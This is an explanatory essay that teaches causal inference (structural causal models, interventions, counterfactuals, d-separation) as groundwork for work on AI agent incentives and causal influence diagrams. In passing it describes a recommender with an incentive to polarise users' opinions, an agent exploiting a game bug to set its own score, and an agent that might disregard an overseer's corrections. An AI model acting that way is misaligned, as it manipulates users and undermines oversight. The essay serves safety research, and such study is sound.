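# Causal inference textbooks as preparation for reading work on AI agent incentives

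## Agent incentives and the causal models behind them

Researchers in incentive analysis, a branch of AI safety research, work out what a planned system would have reason to observe, respond to or control, given its objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the field's main examples, a content recommender. An algorithm chooses a series of posts for a user and earns reward when the user clicks. Its designers want posts that match the user's interests, not polarising posts that change the user's opinions to make the clicks more predictable. The question is whether a reward for clicks still gives the algorithm a reason to change those opinions.

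A recommender that aims for clicks can have an incentive to change its user's opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. It may be easier, for example, to predict what an emotional user will click on. Everitt and colleagues show this formally, using a diagram of the system and a theorem about such diagrams. The theorem rests on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. In their introduction to causal models for researchers interested in safe AI, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues recommend one of Pearl's textbooks for a fuller treatment. But Pearl and his co-authors wrote that book mainly for people who have data and want to estimate an effect. How much must a student know about causality to follow the formal argument, and do the standard textbooks teach it?

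Some vocabulary comes from the study of decisions rather than causality. For Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, an agent is any system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction, including animals and organisations as well as software. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its decision from what it observes, such as "show political posts to users who follow politicians". Reward is the number the agent receives for what happens, here the count of clicks. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of whatever quantity the agent maximises. For example, a policy that brings four clicks with probability 0.5 and none otherwise has an expected utility of two clicks. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility available. Claims about incentives concern optimal policies, so a system that has learned its task badly may behave differently.

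### A garden with a timer

A garden example, adapted from Hammond and colleagues, is an easier introduction to the causal part of the theory than a recommender. Rain falls with probability 0.3. A timer runs the sprinkler on every dry day and never on rainy days. The grass is green if it rains or if the sprinkler runs. A record of 100 typical days would contain 30 rainy days with the sprinkler off and 70 dry days with it on, all with green grass.

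A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, explain it as filtering a data set. To find the probability of rain given that the sprinkler is on, we keep only the 70 days when the sprinkler was on and count the rainy ones. There were none, so P(rain | sprinkler on) = 0. Filtering selects some of the days without changing anything in the garden.

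A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between them, with no cycles, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The garden's graph has three arrows. One runs from rain to the sprinkler, because of the timer. The other two run from rain and from the sprinkler to the grass, which makes rain and the sprinkler the parents of the grass. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows, so the sprinkler and the grass are both descendants of rain. A directed path follows every arrow in its own direction. Two such paths lead from rain to the grass, one directly and one through the sprinkler. The informal answer about the recommender relied on a directed path from posts to opinions to clicks.

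A structural causal model, or SCM, adds a function for each variable. The inputs of the function are the variable's parents and a random background variable, which stands for everything that the modeller has left out. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the garden needs only one background variable, U, and three lines:

- Rain = U, where U is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise
- Sprinkler = 1 − Rain
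- Grass = 1 if Rain = 1 or Sprinkler = 1, and 0 otherwise

All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables, U. Once their values are set, they determine the values of all the other variables. Textbooks call the background variables exogenous and the others endogenous. Everitt and colleagues also require the background variables to be independent of one another, so a modeller who suspects that two variables share a hidden cause has to add that cause to the graph as a separate variable.

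An intervention, which Pearl writes do(X = x), replaces the function that sets X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Suppose a gardener overrides the timer and switches the sprinkler on by hand every morning. The second line becomes Sprinkler = 1, and the arrow from rain to the sprinkler disappears from the graph. The line for rain stays the same, so P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.3. Someone who sees the sprinkler running under the timer can conclude that the day is dry, but the gardener learns nothing about the weather by switching it on by hand.

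The operation assumes that an intervention has no side effects. Pearl and colleagues give the example of a drug that may work differently on a patient who has to take it despite religious objections than on one a doctor merely assigned to it. The modeller has to include any such side effect in the model.

The record of 100 days would not be enough to work out the 0.3. A second garden could produce the same record if its sprinkler came on at random on 70 days in 100 and somehow kept the rain away, while rain fell whenever the sprinkler was off. In that garden the arrow runs from the sprinkler to rain, and switching the sprinkler on by hand would bring the probability of rain down to 0. More generally, Hammond and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the effect of an intervention from the joint distribution (the probabilities of all the combinations of values) alone. One also needs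 the graph, to know which mechanism the intervention replaces.

### Three kinds of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three kinds. Questions of association are about what one can conclude from an observation, questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody changed something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In the garden with the timer, the probability that the grass is green with the sprinkler off is different for each kind of question.

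| Kind of question | Example | Probability of green grass |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A neighbour sees that the sprinkler is off. Is the grass green? | 1 |
| Intervention | The gardener turns the sprinkler off by hand, whatever the weather. Is the grass green? | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual | Yesterday the sprinkler was on and the grass was green. Would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off? | 0 |

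The neighbour can be certain because the timer leaves the sprinkler off only when it rains, and rain makes the grass green. Once the gardener disables the sprinkler, the grass will be green only if it rains, which has probability 0.3.

Computing the counterfactual takes three steps. The first is to infer U from what happened. The sprinkler was on, so yesterday was dry and U was 0. The second is to intervene on the model by setting Sprinkler = 0. The third is to recalculate whether the grass is green with U still at 0. With no rain and no sprinkler, it is not. The gardener's question and the question about yesterday both involve turning the sprinkler off, but the gardener has to average over wet and dry days, while yesterday is known to have been dry.

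Questions of association and intervention need only a causal graph with a probability table for each variable, but counterfactual questions also need the functions that determine each variable. Suppose a simplified recommender tosses a coin to decide whether to show each user a political or an apolitical post, and half of the users in each group click. It may be that half of all users click on anything and the rest on nothing, or that half click only on political posts and the rest only on apolitical ones. Both accounts fit a graph with an arrow from the post to the click, and both give a click rate of one half whichever post the recommender shows. But a user who clicked on a political post would also have clicked on an apolitical one under the first account, and not under the second. The experiment can't show which would have happened, even though it assigns posts at random.

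*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) states the general result that data from one level of the hierarchy almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Association is the lowest level and counterfactuals are the highest. This matters early in the study of incentives because Everitt and colleagues define two of their four incentive concepts using counterfactuals. A reader who knows interventions but has never worked through a counterfactual will get stuck at those definitions.

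### Estimating an effect and analysing a design

Two textbooks will come up repeatedly. Pearl and colleagues wrote *Causal Inference in Statistics*, known as the Primer from its subtitle, to show teachers and students of elementary statistics what they must assume to estimate a causal effect when no experiment is possible. *Elements of Causal Inference*, by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), is for readers who know some probability and statistics or machine learning, and much of it covers methods for learning the causal graph from data.

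The Primer opens with a typical estimation problem. Of 700 patients, 350 chose to take a drug and 350 did not. Among men, 93% of those who took it recovered, against 87% of those who did not. Among women the figures were 73% and 69%. In the whole group, however, only 78% of the drug takers recovered, against 83% of the others. Women took the drug more often and, in the story that goes with the data, their oestrogen made recovery less likely with or without it. Gender is therefore a parent of both drug use and recovery. Given that graph, the right procedure is to take the recovery rates for men and women separately and average them by the share of each in the study:

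- With the drug: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83
- Without it: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

So the drug raises the chance of recovery by about five percentage points. Pearl and colleagues then reuse the same counts, with the two treatment columns swapped, for a story in which the third variable is blood pressure after treatment. The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, so the right answer now comes from the figures for the whole group. The arithmetic is easy in both stories. Knowing which variables to adjust for is harder, and much of the Primer teaches how to do it.

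An analyst of the recommender usually has no data. Peters and colleagues distinguish causal reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from a given causal model, from causal learning, which means inferring the model from observations or experiments. Incentive analysis is almost entirely causal reasoning. The analyst writes down a graph, marks one variable as the agent's decision and another as its utility, and derives what follows.

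When a causal graph has not been learned from data, it often comes from knowing how somebody set the system up. Another example from Peters and colleagues illustrates this, although they use it for a different purpose. A data set contains images of handwritten digits, each with a label. The experimenters may have given a writer the labels and asked for matching images, or the writer may have chosen which digits to write and recorded the labels as well. The two procedures can produce exactly the same distribution of images and labels, but they differ under intervention. Changing the label changes the image only if the writer worked from labels. A statistician who receives the finished data set cannot tell which procedure produced it, but the experimenters can because they know how the data were collected.

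The designers of a recommender are in a similar position for part of their graph. They chose the reward and the algorithm's inputs, so they know what the algorithm observes and that its reward depends on clicks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method requires the analyst to know the causal relationships, but reply that in incentive design these often follow from design choices. This reply is only partly convincing for the recommender, because its designers don't choose whether posts change a user's opinions.

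The gap does less damage than one might expect, because an analyst can draw an arrow without assuming that the influence exists. A function may ignore one of its inputs, so a graph with an arrow also fits models in which the influence is zero, whereas a missing arrow rules the influence out. An analyst who is unsure whether posts change opinions can therefore draw the arrow and find out which incentives would then be possible. This won't show how strong those incentives are, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Measuring how far a month of polarising posts would move people's opinions requires an experiment or an observational study, along with the estimation methods that fill most of the Primer's third chapter.

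## What influence diagrams add to the causal graphs of the textbooks

A textbook causal graph of the recommender would include posts, opinions and clicks as variables of the same kind. It would not show that an algorithm chooses the posts, or that it chooses them to get clicks. An influence diagram adds this information by dividing the variables into three kinds. A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses. A utility node is a number that the agent tries to maximise, and if there are several, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum. All the other variables are ordinary nodes, which some papers call chance nodes and others call structure nodes.

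Influence diagrams also have information links, which are arrows into a decision. An information link from A means that the agent knows the value of A when it decides, though it may ignore that value. Most authors draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as diamonds or octagons, and information links as dashed or dotted lines.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommended intake is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The best intake depends on how active the person is, but the system can't measure physical activity and has only a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from physical activity to both the step count and fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. An information link runs from the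 step count to calorie intake. There is no link from physical activity to calorie intake because the system can't observe physical activity.

### From decision aids to models of agents

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people used them to make their own decisions. The usual reference is a 1984 chapter by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. Later analysts did not need every arrow to be causal, because an arrow between two ordinary nodes could record only that one variable carries information about the other.

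In 1995 David Heckerman and Ross Shachter used influence diagrams to challenge Pearl's account of causality. According to a 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, they thought it was sometimes unclear what an intervention meant, for example an intervention on a person's sex. They preferred to draw each possible intervention as a decision node, and they required every variable that a decision affects to be a descendant of that decision. To answer counterfactual questions, they also required the descendants of a decision to be deterministic functions of their parents.

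Philip Dawid objected to these functions in 2002. A modeller may have to make them up without knowing anything about them, and the choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. The example of the recommender that tossed a coin between political and apolitical posts had this problem, because two different sets of functions fitted the same click rates. Dawid thought a suitable probabilistic model would serve better. But in the same article he described a "functional influence diagram", with functions for every node except the decisions, and Everitt and colleagues credit him with first proposing the kind of model they use. In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to games with several agents.

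For most of this history, researchers studied which observations a decision could safely ignore mainly to find the best policy faster. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues instead wanted to predict what a system would do if its designers trained it to pursue a given objective. They required all the arrows to be causal and called the result a causal influence diagram, or CID. Each ordinary node still had a probability table rather than a function.

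*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) replaced the tables with functions. The 2019 definitions counted events that an agent would welcome but cannot bring about. Under those definitions, a chess program would always have an incentive to intervene on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way of causing it. Carey and colleagues wanted to define what an agent can achieve through its own decision, and their definition used counterfactuals, which require functions.

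### A decision without a function

Formally, a CID is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are divided into decisions, utilities and ordinary variables. In the version that Everitt and colleagues published in 2021, utility nodes have no children. (The 2019 version allowed them to have some.) A structural causal influence model, or SCIM, pronounced "skim", consists of a CID and everything needed to calculate with it, apart from the agent's behaviour. It has four parts, written M = ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

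- G is a CID in which each variable has finitely many possible values, and the values of utility nodes are real numbers.
- E contains one background variable for each node.
- F contains a function for each node except the decisions. The function determines the node's value from its parents and its background variable.
- P is a probability distribution for the background variables, which are independent of one another.

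A textbook structural causal model (SCM) has a function for every variable, whereas a structural causal influence model (SCIM) omits the function for the agent's decision. In a SCIM of a recommender, the modeller specifies how posts change opinions and how posts and opinions lead to clicks, but leaves the agent to choose the function that selects the posts.

A policy, written π, supplies the missing function. It takes the values of the variables the agent observes, together with the decision's own background variable, and returns a decision. The background variable lets the agent randomise, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between two posts. Adding π to the other functions gives M_π = ⟨E, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩, where V is the set of all nodes in the diagram. Every variable in M_π has a function, so M_π is an ordinary SCM, and the textbook definitions of interventions and counterfactuals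 apply to it unchanged.

Because an influence diagram leaves the decision's function unspecified, an analyst can try different policies in the same environment and find the best one. The analyst can also add or remove an information link without rewriting any existing function, since the link could only affect the decision's function. This is necessary for comparing what an agent can achieve with and without an observation.

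### The gardener's decision

The garden example becomes a decision problem if a gardener replaces the timer. Each morning, the gardener looks outside and then decides whether to run the sprinkler. The gardener gains 10 if the grass is green and loses 2 if the sprinkler runs.

Rain is an ordinary node, the sprinkler is a decision, the grass is an ordinary node, and a single utility node combines the benefit with the cost. The graph has five arrows:

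- an information link from rain to the sprinkler
- arrows from rain and from the sprinkler to the grass
- arrows from the grass and from the sprinkler to the utility.

The functions for rain and the grass are the same as in the garden with the timer, so rain still has probability 0.3. The SCIM adds one function, Utility = 10 × Grass − 2 × Sprinkler, and has none for the sprinkler. A policy specifies whether to run the sprinkler on a dry day and whether to run it on a rainy day, so the gardener can choose from four policies that don't randomise.

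| Dry day | Rainy day | Probability of green grass | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.3 | 3 |
| On | On | 1 | 8 |
| On | Off | 1 | 8.6 |
| Off | On | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The best policy is to run the sprinkler on dry days only. The gardener then gets 10 − 2 = 8 on a dry day and 10 on a rainy day, so the expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6. Randomising does not help. If the gardener tosses a coin on dry days and leaves the sprinkler off on rainy ones, the expected utility is 5.8, the average of 8.6 and the 3 from never running the sprinkler.

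Hammond and colleagues use a simpler version in which the grass itself is the utility node and water is free. The gardener's choice on a rainy day then makes no difference, so "always on" is as good as "on when dry". The cost of 2 removes this tie, which is convenient for studying incentives because some definitions require something to be true of every optimal policy.

The best policy is the function Sprinkler = 1 − Rain. The same equation described the timer, so the completed model contains the earlier SCM of the garden, and the earlier answers still hold.

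Some of these answers change if the gardener always runs the sprinkler. A neighbour who sees it on can no longer infer that the day is dry, so P(rain | sprinkler on) rises from 0 to 0.3. The counterfactual probability that yesterday's grass would have been green without the sprinkler also rises from 0 to 0.3, because yesterday may have been rainy. But if somebody disables the sprinkler, the grass is green with probability 0.3 whichever policy the gardener had chosen, because the intervention overrides the policy. Questions about what one can learn from an agent's decision, or what would have happened if it had decided differently, may therefore have no answer until the modeller specifies a policy.

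The order of the steps also matters, because the policy is chosen before the intervention and the agent cannot then revise it. Suppose a neighbour paints the grass green every night. A gardener who hasn't heard about this keeps running the sprinkler on dry days, and the expected utility stays at 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 8.6. A gardener who knew in advance would leave the sprinkler off and get 10. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions to which an agent can adapt its policy from those to which it cannot. Applying the textbook definition to M_π gives the second kind.

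### Why every arrow has to be causal

The gardener could find the best policy from a diagram that was not fully causal, but an analyst could not always work out the gardener's incentives from one. Everitt and colleagues show this in an appendix, using pairs of models that look the same in any data but differ in their incentives.

They write the models in letters alone, but the recommender can serve as an example. Let D be 1 if the algorithm shows a polarising post and 0 if it shows a neutral one. Let X be 1 if the user's opinion becomes more extreme, and suppose that X = D, so polarising posts always have this effect and neutral posts never do. Two models could explain the clicks. In an opinion-driven model, Clicks = X + D, so a polarising post gets one click directly and a second by changing the user's opinion. In a post-driven model, Clicks = 2D, so both clicks come directly from the post,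 and the graph has no arrow from opinions to clicks.

| Post | Opinion | Clicks, opinion-driven | Clicks, post-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (D = 0) | Unchanged (X = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Polarising (D = 1) | More extreme (X = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Polarising (D = 1) | Held at X = 0 by an intervention | 1 | 2 |

Whatever policy the algorithm follows, only the first two rows occur, and the models agree on both. The company could try every policy and record the posts, opinions and clicks without finding out which model is correct. Even a randomised experiment on posts would show only that polarising posts bring two more clicks. To tell the models apart, somebody would have to intervene on the opinion itself, as in the last row.

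The incentives differ between the two models, however. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can affect its utility through that variable. The algorithm has such an incentive on the user's opinion in the opinion-driven model, where half of its clicks depend on the opinion changing. In the post-driven model, the change in opinion is a side effect that adds nothing to the algorithm's utility. A designer who wanted to stop the manipulation could remove the reward for it in the opinion-driven model, but the post-driven model has no such reward to remove.

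Everitt and colleagues also state that X has positive value of control in the opinion-driven model, meaning that the agent could get more utility if it could choose how X is set. With the numbers given, whether this is true depends on which values X can take. If X can only be 0 or 1, the algorithm already earns the maximum of two clicks by showing the polarising post, so control over opinions would add nothing. The graph still allows value of control, since other functions with the same arrows would produce it.

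Heckerman and Shachter's condition does not distinguish the two models. It requires the variables that a decision affects to be descendants of the decision, and in both graphs opinions and clicks are descendants of the post. The condition is too weak only for explaining how the algorithm gets clicks. It is adequate for choosing a post, because the polarising post gets two clicks in both models.

The other pair of models in the appendix differs in the direction of one arrow, between two variables that the decision does not affect. Suppose that in the garden it rains exactly when the sky is cloudy. The correct graph has an arrow from clouds to rain, and the incorrect one reverses it. Both fit the same records. In the correct model, dispersing the clouds on a rainy morning would stop the rain, and the gardener would turn the sprinkler on. In the incorrect model, the rain would continue and the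 sprinkler would stay off. Only the correct graph shows that the gardener's best decision responds to the clouds. Heckerman and Shachter's condition has no bearing on this arrow, because the sprinkler affects neither clouds nor rain.

The value of information is an exception. Everitt and colleagues note that their results about it also hold for influence diagrams that are not causal. Whether observing a variable before deciding is useful depends on what the variable indicates about the utility, and a correlation can be as good an indication as a cause.

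### Hidden causes and unknown mechanisms

Hidden common causes are one of the main problems covered in the textbooks. If the investigators in the Primer's drug study had never recorded gender, they could not have separated its effect on recovery from the drug's. Much of the theory of estimation is about when one can estimate an effect despite such a gap in the data.

Because the background variables of a SCIM are independent, the modeller has to draw a common cause as a node. In the calorie example, that node is physical activity, which affects both the step count and fitness. Calling it "unobserved" means only that no information link connects it to the decision, whereas a statistician uses the word for a variable that is missing from the data. An incentive analyst may know a great deal about physical activity even though the agent sees only the step count.

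This makes hidden causes easier to handle than they are in estimation, but leaving one out can still lead to a wrong conclusion. If the diagram omitted physical activity, it would contain only the information link from the step count to calorie intake and the arrow from calorie intake to fitness. An analyst would then conclude that the system had no reason to collect step counts, even though they are its only clue to how much the person should eat.

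An unobserved node can also represent the agent's own ignorance. If the agent does not know how a variable depends on its parents, the modeller can add an extra parent whose value determines the relationship, give each value a prior probability, and draw no information link from it to the decision. Everitt and colleagues argue, in an appendix to the 2019 paper, that assuming an optimal policy is therefore less restrictive than it looks, because the policy can be optimal even for a newly built system that does not know how its environment works.

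Suppose the gardener doesn't know whether the sprinkler's pump works, and running it lowers utility by 2 either way. The modeller adds a node for the pump, which works with probability q, and draws an arrow from it to the grass. On a dry day, running the sprinkler gives an expected utility of 10q − 2, while leaving it off gives 0, so the gardener should run it on dry days if q is greater than 0.2. With q = 0.5, the expected utility of this policy is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. Everitt and colleagues likewise add a node for what is unknown when they model an agent that makes many decisions in an unfamiliar environment. Information links from earlier outcomes to later decisions allow the agent to learn.

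### Who chooses the variables?

Causal graphs and influence diagrams both require the modeller to choose a list of variables. In the comments on Hammond and colleagues' introduction to causal models, a reader objected that something has to divide the world into parts before anyone can draw arrows between them. The reader argued that people mostly divide it in the same way, but that an AI system might not.

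Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the variables are like a frame of reference. Each needs well-defined ways to measure and set it. Once people agree on these, causality is objective, because anyone who sets the same variables and measures the same outcomes will find the same distribution.

The reader answered with a story about a sensor that turns on lawn sprinklers when it detects a violet cube. The owner puts down a cube, goes away for a week and comes back to dead grass. The cube was covered in a fine mixture of red and blue paint, which looked violet to the owner but did not trigger the sensor. Everitt thought the story involved two variables, because the owner and the sensor measured colour differently. He thought careful testing would usually deal with such mismatches, but did not rule out that they could become a problem with a superintelligent system. He added that ordinary language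 has the same difficulty, and that his group mostly uses causal models to describe AI systems clearly.

This is a good answer to the charge that causal claims are merely subjective, but it also sets a standard that some incentive analyses may not meet. In one of its main examples, *Agent Incentives* asks whether a model that predicts students' grades responds to a student's race. Its definition of responding involves an intervention on race. Heckerman and Shachter complained in 1995 that it is unclear how anyone would set a person's sex, and it is no clearer how anyone would set a person's race.

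The answer also does not help with variables the modeller has not thought of. Everitt and colleagues mention in the 2019 paper that somebody showed that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary computer code. In principle, an agent could use this to give itself a high score without completing the game. A designer who drew a diagram with nodes for the moves, the state of the game and the score would probably have left out the program that calculates the score, and no test on the graph could then have revealed an incentive to change it.

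Everitt and colleagues call for more systematic modelling principles. When the structure is uncertain, they suggest repeating the analysis with several possible graphs, which is practical because each analysis is quick. However, repeating the analysis cannot supply a variable missing from all the graphs.

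## Reading paths in a graph: what an agent gains from observing

The gardener's best policy is to run the sprinkler only on dry days, which has an expected utility of 8.6. A gardener who couldn't see whether it was raining would do best to run it every day, with an expected utility of 8. Seeing the rain therefore raises the attainable expected utility by 8.6 − 8 = 0.6. The gain from observing a variable before deciding is called that variable's value of information.

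Calculating the 0.6 required every function and probability in the model. An analyst who has only the graph can't calculate it, but can often tell whether an observation could have any value. To do this, the analyst uses d-separation, a rule for reading from a graph whether two variables must be independent once certain others are known.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose the garden has a barometer that reads "wet" or "dry" and is right on 95% of rainy days and 95% of dry days. Over 1,000 days, 300 of them rainy, it reads "wet" on 285 rainy days and 35 dry ones. The probability of rain given a "wet" reading is therefore 285/320, or about 0.89. (In reality, air pressure affects both, but the value of information does not require causal arrows, so an arrow from rain to the barometer will do.)

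For d-separation, a path may follow arrows in either direction. Any three consecutive variables on a path form a chain, a fork or a collider.

In a chain, all the arrows point the same way, as in rain → barometer → message. A housemate reads the barometer and texts the result to the gardener, but gets it wrong one time in ten. A "wet" message raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.72. But if the gardener has already seen the barometer read "wet", the probability is 0.89 whichever message arrives. Once the gardener knows the middle variable, the message provides no further evidence about rain.

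In a fork, both arrows leave the middle variable, as in barometer ← rain → umbrella. Suppose a neighbour carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days, or 34% of days overall. On days when the barometer reads "wet", the neighbour carries one 81% of the time. Rain affects both the barometer and the neighbour, but the barometer doesn't affect the neighbour. Once we know that it is raining, the probability of an umbrella is 90% whatever the barometer reads.

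In a collider, both arrows enter the middle variable, as in rain → grass ← sprinkler. Suppose the gardener ignores the weather and tosses a coin to decide whether to run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler are then independent, and 1,000 typical days look like this:

| | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 150 days, green | 150 days, green |
| Dry | 350 days, green | 350 days, brown |

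The probability of rain is 0.3 whether or not the sprinkler ran. Among the 650 days with green grass, the sprinkler ran on 500, and 150 of those were rainy, which is still 0.3. The sprinkler was off on the other 150, and all of them were rainy, because only rain could have made the grass green. Keeping only the days with green grass created this dependence between rain and the sprinkler by removing the 350 days with neither.

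Conditioning on a descendant of the grass has the same effect. If a visitor praises the grass on half of the green days and on none of the brown days, keeping only the days with praise also leaves out every day with neither rain nor sprinkler.

The full rule puts the three patterns together. A set of known variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either of the following:

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z
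- a collider such that neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A path is open given a set of variables Z if Z does not block it. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, and if any path is open they are d-connected. Variables that Z d-separates are independent given Z in every model with that graph. D-connected variables are dependent given Z in at least one such model, though not necessarily in all.

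### What a barometer is worth

The value of information of a variable X is the difference between the best expected utility with and without an information link from X to the decision, keeping the rest of the graph the same. X can't be a descendant of the decision, because the link would then create a cycle. For example, the gardener can't base this morning's decision on how the grass looks this evening.

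A gardener who sees only the barometer should run the sprinkler when it reads "dry", since rain is then very unlikely. When it reads "wet", the expected utility is 10 − 2 = 8 with the sprinkler on and 10 × 0.89 = 8.9 with it off, so the gardener should leave it off. The expected utility of this policy is 0.68 × 8 + 0.32 × 8.906 = 8.29.

| What the gardener sees | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
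| Nothing | 8 |
| Barometer only | 8.29 |
| Rain only | 8.6 |
| Rain and barometer | 8.6 |

The barometer is worth 0.29 to a gardener who can't see the rain and nothing to one who can. Seeing the rain is also worth less to a gardener who has a barometer, 0.31 instead of 0.6.

This can mislead an analyst who tests observations one at a time. Suppose the gardener can't see the rain but has two barometers that are always right. The gardener loses nothing if either one is removed, because the other remains, but loses 0.6 if both are removed.

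### The graphical criterion

In Theorem 9 of *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give a graphical criterion for the value of information, for diagrams with one decision. Write D for the decision, Pa^D for its parents (the variables the agent observes) and U^D for the utility nodes that descend from D. An observation X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation, and the set after the bar contains the decision and all the observations except X. An observation is requisite if it fails this condition. To test a variable that the agent does not observe, the analyst first adds an information link from it to the decision. The theorem is that X has positive value of information in at least one model with the given graph if and only if X is requisite after the link is added.

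In the garden, the path barometer ← rain → grass → utility connects the barometer to the utility. If the gardener sees the rain, that observation blocks the path at the fork, so the barometer is nonrequisite. Otherwise, the path is open.

The conditioning set includes the decision because any observation with an information link can affect the utility by changing what the agent does. The path barometer → sprinkler → utility exists even when the barometer is useless. Conditioning on the sprinkler blocks that path, so the test checks whether the barometer provides information about the utility of a given choice.

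The other observations belong in the set because they can make X useless, as the rain does to the barometer, or make it useful. Suppose a weather service sends the gardener a coded message, "A" or "B", and a key decided by a coin toss. If the key is heads, "A" means rain and "B" means dry. If it is tails, the meanings are reversed. Without the key, either message is equally likely on wet and dry days, so the gardener can do no better than 8. The key alone doesn't help the gardener predict the weather either. With both, the gardener knows the weather and gets 8.6. The path is key → message ← rain → grass → utility, and it is open only because the gardener has seen the message, which is a collider.

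The same test shows a risk in hiding information from the system that predicts students' grades. In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. If the system sees the school, race has no value of information. If a designer hides the school, hoping to make the system fairer, the path from race to the grade opens, and a system that later gained access to race could use it to predict better. Everitt and colleagues add that the system may gain this access by accident, through an unexpected correlation between race and one of its inputs.

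### Why dependence is not enough

In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, first published in 1999, Nielsen and Jensen (2013) proposed a similar criterion for leaving redundant variables out of strategies to save computation. Their conditioning set contained all the observations, including X, but not the decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this makes every observation look useless, because a variable already in the set can't provide anything further. Even the rain would fail the test, although seeing it is worth 0.6. Removing X from the set without adding the decision would leave the path barometer → sprinkler → utility open, so the barometer would wrongly seem useful to a gardener who can see the rain.

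Everitt and colleagues found a second fault, in the proof. Nielsen and Jensen argued that because the utility depends on X, X is worth observing. A less accurate barometer shows why this doesn't follow. If it is right on only 90% of days, it reads "wet" on 270 rainy days and 70 dry ones in 1,000, so a "wet" reading means rain with probability 0.79. After that reading, leaving the sprinkler off gives an expected utility of 7.9, while running it still gives 8. The gardener should run it whatever the barometer reads, so the barometer has no value, although its readings are good evidence about the rain.

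Utility can depend on a variable that affects only how widely the utility varies around its average. Learning that variable would not change the expected utility of any choice. The observation would therefore have no value, because an observation has value only if it changes which decision is best.

The theorem on the value of information needs its own proof because the textbook result that d-separation is complete guarantees only that d-connected variables are dependent in some model, not that an agent could get higher expected utility by observing one of them. Everitt and colleagues prove this further step by building, for any graph with a requisite observation, a model in which that observation raises the agent's expected utility.

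*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) explains the construction using coin tosses. If the open path from X to the utility contains no colliders, the model places a coin toss on the path and makes X a copy of the result. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. It can always earn 1 by copying X, but averages only 0.5 without seeing it. If the path contains colliders, there are several coins, and each collider shows only whether the coins on either side of it landed the same way. An agent that sees X can work out each coin in turn until it reaches the one it has to match. Without X, the agent is like the gardener who has the coded message but not the key, because it knows which coins match but not how any of them landed.

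### What the criterion can and cannot establish

The criterion is sound, meaning that a nonrequisite observation has no value in any model with that graph. If the graph is correct, an analyst can therefore rule out an incentive to make that observation without knowing any probabilities.

It is also complete, which means that every requisite observation has value in some model with the same graph, though not necessarily in all of them. The barometers with 95% and 90% accuracy have the same graph, but only the first has value for a gardener who can't see the rain. Completeness ensures that no other test using only the graph could rule out more. An analyst needs numbers to dismiss the barometer with 90% accuracy, or to find out how strong an incentive is.

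Removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph. In the garden graph with both rain and barometer observed, the minimal reduction keeps the link from rain and drops the one from the barometer. Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy uses only the links that remain, so removing all nonrequisite observations at once loses nothing, unlike removing both of the perfect barometers. They use the minimal reduction again in their tests for other incentives, including response incentives.

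Other optimal policies may still use a nonrequisite observation. If water were free, for example, a gardener who consulted the barometer on rainy days would do as well as one who ignored it. Carey and colleagues make the same point about recruitment. If a candidate's gender is immaterial, a recruiter does not need to treat men and women differently to perform optimally, but the criterion does not rule out different treatment. They also describe an agent that might ignore a human overseer's corrections. If a corrective instruction can reach the agent's decision only through observations with no value, some optimal policy disregards the instruction.

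### When there are several decisions

Many agents act repeatedly, and what they do at one step can change what they see at the next. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the theorem to some diagrams of such agents. They follow a procedure that Nilsson and Lauritzen proved sound in 2000, removing one nonrequisite link at a time and retesting the graph after each removal.

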